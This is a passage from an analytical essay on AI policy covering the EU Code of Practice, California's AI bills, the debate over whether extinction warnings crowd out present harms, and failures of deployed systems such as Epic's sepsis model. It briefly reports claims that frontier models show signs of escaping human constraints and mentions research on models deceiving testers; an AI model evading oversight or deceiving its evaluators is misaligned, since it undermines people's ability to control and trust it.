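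Experts have criticised the threshold both as too high and as too low. In December 2023, Hacker (2023) considered it too high because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. By July 2025, the experts who drafted the Act's Code of Practice worried that it would soon cover hundreds of models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces part of the Code, they wrote that they had expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or enforce the rules only for risks specific to frontier models.

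### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Act leaves the detailed list of systemic risks to the Code of Practice. A company can sign the Code or show in another way that it complies with the law. Independent experts wrote the Code in four working groups, with comments from hundreds of participants. Bareis and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio's appointment as a chair as one sign that the catastrophe narrative was shaping policy. The names listed in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) are more mixed evidence of this. Bengio's group dealt with technical safeguards, while Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. The vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British institute, but also Anka Reuel, who later scored developers' reports on social impacts, and Rishi Bommasani, a co-founder of the laboratory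 that wants to take both AI and its bottlenecks seriously.

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists six risks in the first draft, and later versions dropped or merged some of them:

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
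| Second draft | The same, with automated research now part of loss of oversight | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final Code | The same four | Companies must consider it, but may conclude that it is not systemic |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included large-scale discrimination among five risks that companies had to treat as systemic. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. That draft also let companies choose whether to include privacy, sexual images of children and damage to the environment. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, attribute the change on discrimination to the second draft instead.

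Civil liberties groups had objected from the beginning. Commenting on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) complained that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights that people could already document. The drafters gave three main reasons for giving safety risks even more weight in the third version.

The drafters wanted compliance to be easy, and many companies already had safety frameworks of the kind 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from 15 or so organisations and individual experts, replied that nearly all these frameworks ignored human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. This is an example of co-production, because companies had written frameworks about the dangers they expected, and drafters then used those frameworks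 as a model for the law.

The drafters also argued that discrimination depends on the finished product, so other laws and the Act's rules for high-risk uses would deal with it better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found a gap in this plan. If a company uses a large model to build a letter-writing assistant, and the assistant writes weaker job references for women, it may not count as a high-risk use. A hiring program does count, but a company selling one would have to reduce only the risks it could reasonably deal with through its own design and documentation, and it could not retrain a model that another company built.

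The drafters argued from the legal definition of systemic risk that discrimination is not "specific" to the most advanced models, because small, old models discriminate too. The Act's lead negotiators wrote to the Commission to reject this reading, and CDT argued that a model used in thousands of products can do harm on a new scale without any new ability. CDT also cited evidence that some prejudice grows with capability. In one line of research, larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who spoke it.

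The text gave both sides some support. The definition contains the word "specific", but the explanatory paragraph on systemic risk mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The same definition was already in force when the first two drafts made discrimination a compulsory risk to assess, so the definition alone cannot explain the change.

Commercial and political pressure better explains the timing. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant in one workshop told civil society groups that companies needed lighter requirements so Europe would not miss out on innovation. The letter's signatories feared that the chairs were cutting the Code down to win more signatures, and Torchio and Goodger add that American officials were lobbying against the rules. Drafters had a legal argument for leaving discrimination out, based on the capability premise, and the pressure gave them a reason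 to use it.

Under the final Code, a company must assess the four named risks in every case. It must also list other possible risks, considering examples such as discrimination, privacy, mental health and concentrated power, and decide which are systemic. One test is again whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version for no longer ranking systemic risks, but in practice it still separates risks that a company must assess from risks that it can rule out, and discrimination is in the second group.

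The Code also requires companies to forecast their models' capabilities. For each risk, companies normally set levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest level any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. Beliefs about future AI that once appeared in essays or forum posts are now included in documents that companies give to the EU's AI Office.

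### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The centre had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Bareis and colleagues quote the bill on the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

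| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
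| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the state, including over harm that had occurred | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by their size and cost instead of by where people use them. He wrote that a small model that makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data might be more dangerous, and that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53 kept the same computation threshold, and the main provision it dropped was the duty to prevent catastrophe, which the companies had fought hardest. Newsom's objection to regulating by size therefore affected the final law less than the industry's objection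 to liability did.

SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The harm must also come from a single incident, so the law would not count a chatbot encouraging 60 people to injure themselves in separate conversations, even though there would be enough victims. The law does not depend on anyone expecting superintelligence. A terrorist who used a chatbot's instructions to poison 51 people could meet the definition.

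Wang compares SB 1047 with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. The blueprint defines safety broadly enough to cover discrimination by systems that are working normally. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to work together on it. That looseness can help build a coalition, but a law has to define safety, and the definition will probably leave out some group's concern.

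### Laws that start from use

Many AI laws don't depend on assumptions about future capability. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The calculation is the same whether the tool is a simple scoring formula or the latest language model.

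Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. Their operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images. The act covers much of the harm in Harris's example.

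These laws began with a known injury, as Vinsel recommends for research, but they do not always work well. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 New York employers, they found bias audits on the websites of only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it. Laws that begin with a known injury can also come late. People had been making fake sexual images with AI for more than seven years before Congress acted.

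### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

By late 2026 the strong form of the capability premise had reached the highest levels of government. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump proposed calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence" and told other leaders that whoever wins it, wins. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that such language distorts policy by making software sound like a mind. Sinha notes that the name "artificial intelligence" was promotional too. John McCarthy chose it in 1955 for a grant proposal, largely to set his project apart from cybernetics, a rival field.

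Trump concluded that the United States must win a race. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, reached a more cautious conclusion. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). However, the essay is not law and does not show what Chinese officials will require of companies.

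On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then:

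perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

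The EU's threshold has a related weakness, since a developer that finds a more efficient method can build a stronger model with the same amount of computation. A limit on perplexity might influence laboratories' research even more directly, by giving them a reason to improve whatever the limit does not measure. Tests for specific dangerous abilities would be harder to evade this way, but companies and governments would have to keep inventing new tests.

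### Do these stories narrow the options?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about AI's future can narrow the policies that governments consider. They compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts that superintelligence will destroy humanity unless governments stop it. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, wants researchers to work with marginalised communities and to refuse to build harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three manifestos treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They see similar thinking in the policies of the EU, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China.

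"Fixed unless people act" is an odd kind of determinism. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is urging treatment. The manifestos tend to offer one remedy and dismiss others, which is a better reason to worry about narrowing. But Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text for each camp and acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

Some of Oldenburg and Papyshev's policy examples are more varied than their argument implies. They describe President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as centred on capability, because it required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they say this approach sidelines labour and the economy. But the order also had separate sections on workers and discrimination, and Wang reads it as covering civil rights and job disruption as well as biological weapons. Oldenburg and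 Papyshev also object that the EU AI Act's risk categories are rigid, although the European Commission can amend both the list of high-risk uses and the computation threshold.

The capability premise does not seem to have narrowed lawmaking as a whole, which would have made laws about ordinary uses rarer or weaker where the premise was widely accepted. California adopted a law on catastrophic risks and a law on chatbots within two weeks of each other. EU negotiators added provisions on systemic risk to a law about uses of AI and kept its rules on those uses. The premise also did not lead governments to a single policy. Trump used it to argue for a race, while the *Qiushi* essay used it to argue for stronger controls.

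The Code of Practice is the best evidence for a narrower claim about how the definition of systemic risk affected the list of compulsory risks. Once negotiators had defined systemic risk by what only the most advanced models can do, anyone who wanted discrimination on the list had to show that it was specific to those models, however much harm it did. Biological weapons and loss of control met that test almost automatically. To find out whether the definition or the lobbying mattered more, a researcher could interview the drafters and compare their working papers from the weeks between the second and third drafts.

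## Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

When the EU's drafters took discrimination off the list of compulsory risks, they did what present-harm critics had feared since 2023. In a talk in Berlin that June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, treated warnings of extinction as an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance, according to *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that* (Meyer, 2023). Deborah Raji said a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start solving at once. In October, Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

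### The argument and its rival

Legislators, editors and funders have limited time, and they watch one another to decide what deserves it, as four AI researchers argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Extinction is about the largest harm anyone can imagine, so once it is on the agenda, a wrongly refused benefit claim looks trivial. The choice of subject also affects who is heard. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation. It quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who said that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The people who count as experts then recommend more work on the risks they know. The editorial added that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries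 to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Attention to extinction could crowd out present harms without anyone acting in bad faith, and even if the danger of extinction were real. Some critics therefore added an argument about timing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It adds that if the people who signed the extinction statement thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres.

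The rival argument is that concern about one AI risk raises concern about others. Someone who comes to believe that AI could escape control may find it easier to believe that a hiring program is unfair, and an auditor with the legal right to inspect a model can look for both problems. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. On this view, any subjects that extinction crowds out may be outside AI.

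Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, used to accept the crowding-out argument and has since said publicly that he was wrong. He divides the argument into a claim about individual opinions and a claim about the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks events have supported neither. In his view, the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

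### How both can look true

Suppose that the public, the press and politicians give AI's risks 100 units of attention, of which 80 go to present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, the total rises to 150 units, of which 90 go to present harms. Their share of attention has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent, but the amount they receive has risen by 10 units. A critic who says that present harms have lost attention and an opponent who says they have gained it can therefore both cite correct figures, because the critic is measuring the share and the opponent the amount.

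Neither figure settles whether crowding out happened, because that depends on what present harms would have received without the warnings:

| | Total | Present harms | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After the warnings | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Without the warnings, if they caused all the growth | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Without the warnings, if ChatGPT would have caused the same growth | 150 | 120 | 30 |

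If the warnings caused all the growth, present harms received 10 more units because of them. If ChatGPT would have brought the same growth anyway, present harms received 30 fewer. The second possibility is a serious one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the interest and investment that critics blame on talk of extinction, and that it probably also caused much of that talk.

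The share of attention each risk gets also matters more where space is limited. A newspaper can print more articles about AI, but it has only one front page, so a story about extinction there can displace one about present harms.

### Public opinion

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by showing warnings to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

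Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

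The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading none. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
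| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

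The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first experiment, more capable of causing immediate harm too. This gives the rival argument some support, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. The only sign of crowding out is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, the same rating rose slightly. The third was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement rather than one of each kind, but it was larger and gives no reason to believe the drop was real.

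Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. The equal impact ratings are odd, because extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. Perhaps some participants found it hard to imagine extinction as a real event, or rated how much the outcome would affect them personally.

These results are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and most participants had probably heard warnings of extinction before the experiments began. Participants could also give every risk the highest rating, whereas foundations and legislative committees have limited money and time and must turn some things down. Funders and legislators also listen to lobbyists, colleagues and voters, whom the experiments did not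 include. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding and expertise unresolved. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

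A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, judged by whether the message would make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and did no better than fourth out of six even among people aged 18 to 24.

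This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them raised concern. Three sentences are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Still, if more than two years of talk about extinction had distracted people from jobs and children, it is hard to see why those subjects would rank so far ahead.

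Trippenbach and several co-authors work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because rules made for those reasons, such as independent audits and testing before release, could also reduce catastrophic risks. People worried about extinction would then be relying on public attention to present harms, the reverse of the critics' accusation that they divert attention from those harms. This strategy also carries a risk for the people harmed now, because campaigners could lose interest in them after winning the testing rules they wanted.

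Search data give a rougher picture of public attention. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the safety camp estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 related topics, people and organisations. Ten of the effects were too small to tell from zero. Of the other four, searches for Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The researcher called this weak evidence because the simple model behind the estimates could easily have missed other causes. Several critics of the warnings, including Whittaker and Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the 2023 letters. Those followers may have come because the critics attacked the letters, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean more attention to the harms they study.

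Trippenbach and colleagues tracked searches until September 2025, though for different phrases. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out and otherwise stayed very low. The large peaks were in searches for "AI suicide", after news reports about people who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. During the biggest, in August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply and searches for "AI extinction" rose a little. Here a present harm seems to have drawn attention to regulation, and perhaps to the distant risk as well. (Search figures of this kind are relative, so a line near zero means few searches compared with the highest peak, and could still be a lot of people.)

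### Philanthropic money

The same researcher looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations concerned with present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

| Donor | Recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million (5 years) | $1.33 million (3 years) |
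| Ford | AI for the People | $0.30 million | none listed |
| Ford | DAIR | $1.00 million (3 years) | $1.10 million (2 years) |
| MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $0.50 million (2 years) |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.20 million (2 years) | $0.35 million (2 years) |
| MacArthur | DAIR | $1.00 million (2 years) | none listed |

The grants totalled $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement, so the warnings did not cause a sudden collapse in funding. But the total rose only 7 per cent in two years, less than inflation, and foundations often decide on grants many months ahead. Three recipients are also too few to represent the field.

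Later pledges are much larger. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. In October 2025, a coalition that included Ford, MacArthur and the Mozilla Foundation launched Humanity AI, promising $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education and labour. That averages $100 million a year, roughly the scale of Coefficient Giving's current AI safety funding. Pledges are easier to make than grants, and some of this money might have gone to similar projects anyway. Even so, the money available for work on present harms seems to have grown while donors were also spending more on catastrophic risks.

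Money spent on catastrophic risks might not otherwise have gone to present harms. Coefficient Giving also pays for work on malaria, pandemics and the treatment of farm animals. If it stopped worrying about AI, it would be more likely to spend the money on those causes than on audits of hiring software. If so, its spending on extinction risk has crowded out work on causes such as malaria. Crowding out within AI is more plausible at a foundation or government agency that has a fixed budget for "AI and society" and gets applications from both camps. Comparing how such funders scored applications before and after 2023 would be a better test than adding up grants from donors who never disagreed about what to support.

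### Legislative time

The crowding-out argument ought to be strongest for legislatures, because their committees have limited time. In 2023 Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that companies' research reports were misdirecting regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios. The Bletchley summit that November is some evidence for this. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The British organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with the subjects they had left out.

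The American government was addressing present harms to some extent. Biden's executive order, issued days before the Bletchley Park summit, had sections on discrimination and workers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

The most detailed evidence on American legislators suggests that they neglected present harms for a reason other than concern about extinction. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. Leach found that industry witnesses kept expressing three beliefs that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits,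 nobody can stop it, and America must lead. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman said that his company hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach argues that these beliefs pushed present harms aside because they made any damage seem acceptable. Fear of extinction was not one of the three beliefs. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". So the capability premise may well have drawn some attention away from present harms in the Senate, but mostly because of the benefits people expected from AI. However, Leach was looking for familiar ideas about progress and did not measure how long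 anyone spent on each subject, which could be done from the public recordings.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from extinction at the Paris summit in February 2025, and welcomes this because resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. If extinction had been taking time from work on present harms, work on discrimination should then have recovered. But governments were losing interest in discrimination too. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, the British institute gave up work on bias in February, and the EU's drafters made discrimination optional in March. Interest in both subjects probably fell because they had become obstacles to a race for economic growth and national advantage.

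The EU Code is still the best case for crowding out, though even there lobbying may have mattered more than fear.

Legislators told to concentrate on present harms still have to choose which ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues. The near-term dangers it lists from the committee's work include cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation, but not discrimination. The article argues that a focus on either immediate harms or extinction can miss what AI does to people in poorer countries.

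### Researchers' careers

A doctoral student who spends five years studying whether models deceive their testers cannot spend those years studying welfare software. But research on welfare software has not necessarily lost a researcher, because the student might otherwise have gone to work for a bank.

Roytburg and Miller sorted conference papers and found them almost evenly divided between safety and ethics, so safety has not driven ethics out of computer science. But their count doesn't show whether the split would have been different without the money and jobs that came with the fear of catastrophe.

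Some jobs in AI ethics disappeared for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during layoffs in March 2023. The Microsoft closure was reported before the letter calling for a pause came out.

A useful study would follow applicants to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and compare those who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar abilities and similar worries about AI. If many of the rejected applicants went on to study discrimination or labour, the programme would be drawing people away from those subjects. If most of them became software engineers, it would be adding researchers to the study of AI's risks.

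## Which risks fall out of view when AI is assumed to be powerful?

A risk can go unstudied even when no other risk competes with it for funding or attention. People who assume that AI works well have little reason to check whether it does, or to ask who gets hurt when it fails. Critics have named many risks that might be overlooked this way, from faulty hospital software to a crash in AI share prices, but researchers have studied some of them quite thoroughly.

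### A test for neglect

Every list of priorities has a bottom. A foundation that ranks a risk tenth may still pay for enough research on it, so a low rank is not the same as neglect. A risk is neglected if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has documented the harm.
2. The people affected, or others who speak for them, have asked for it to be studied.
3. Researchers, companies and public bodies have done little about it, considering how many people are exposed.

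This is close to the definition of undone science, except that the harm must already have happened. The third condition also needs a date, because researchers can ignore a risk for years before many of them start studying it. In each case, it helps to ask whether anyone had studied the risk before the harm became well known, and who paid for that research.

A risk can pass this test for reasons unrelated to the capability premise. That premise also differs from the belief that a particular product works. A hospital manager can trust a piece of software without having any opinion about superintelligence.

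### The functionality assumption

Trust in particular products is the subject of a paper by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They started with a spreadsheet of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which something sold as AI or as "data-driven" had done harm by failing, and sorted the failures into four types:

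- **Impossible tasks.** No program could do the job with any data that exist. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would detect criminality from a person's face.
- **Engineering failures.** The builders design or test the system badly. Idaho set limits on assistance for disabled people with a formula based on old records, after throwing out two-thirds of them because of errors.
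- **Post-deployment failures.** The system meets conditions its builders did not prepare for. Someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, and the search engine returned a list of things not to do.
- **Communication failures.** The seller misleads the buyer. A company called ScaleFactor offered AI that would replace accountants, but dozens of human accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work.

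Raji and colleagues expected salespeople to assume that AI works, but were more surprised to find ethicists and policymakers doing the same. Much research on fairness, for example, looks for ways to make a program's decisions fairer with the least loss of accuracy, which makes sense only if the program was accurate to begin with. A hiring program that chose applicants by lottery would select men and women at about the same rate, so it would do very well in the bias audit that New York City requires, even though its choices would have nothing to do with applicants' ability to do the job. Similarly, telling rejected borrowers how to improve their scores is useful only if the scores measure how likely they are to repay.

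Whether an AI product works matters for policy because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. That makes the case for acting against it much easier to argue, and consumer law already covers some of these cases. In the United States, the FTC can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

The 283 cases cannot show how often AI fails, since journalists rarely report that a program worked. Some harms also depend on a program working, as when police use accurate face recognition to identify protesters. Not everyone assumes that AI works, and Raji and colleagues credit the US Food and Drug Administration with guidelines that make companies demonstrate how well AI in medical devices performs.

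### Epic's sepsis alerts

One of their examples of an engineering failure, a program that warns of sepsis, has since become the best-studied case of its kind. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. The program, offered by the medical records software company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when doctors and data scientists in Michigan published a test of how well it had worked in their hospital.

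The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute summarises the results in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the program missed 1,709 of those, or 67 per cent. It nevertheless sent alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, or roughly 6,900 stays. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

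Epic had reported much better figures. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, pointed out that this trained the program to predict the sepsis doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, but a doctor who is already treating a patient does not need the alert.

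Researchers usually summarise the performance of such programs by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Test | Version | AUC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | First | 0.76–0.83 | not given |
| Five Colorado hospitals, 2017 | First | 0.73 | 44% |
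| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the researchers defined sepsis differently and chose different thresholds. Sepsis was also more than twice as common among the Colorado patients as among those in Michigan, which by itself makes an alert more likely to be correct.

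Researchers in Colorado had studied the risk two years before the Michigan study. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) judged the program moderately accurate and better than the scoring system their hospitals already used. But they found that its score typically crossed the threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. One co-author worked for Epic, and the paper names no funder. The more critical Michigan study had support from NHLBI, so public money helped fund the finding that a product already on sale did not perform as advertised.

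In response to the criticism, Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits and found the new one better at all four health systems. False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of patients with sepsis, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

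Between about 2018 and 2021, the program meets the test for neglect reasonably well. Its errors are well documented, though a missed alert doesn't prove that a patient died, since a doctor may notice the sepsis anyway. Few patients probably knew about the software, so clinicians had to speak up for them, as Singh did when he called for more oversight.

The test would have a different result today. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 per cent of American hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 74 per cent had checked for bias. Fewer had checked all or most of their models, with 71 per cent doing so for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and about half of those surveyed did not reply, so the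 real figures may be lower. Small and rural hospitals were less likely to check.

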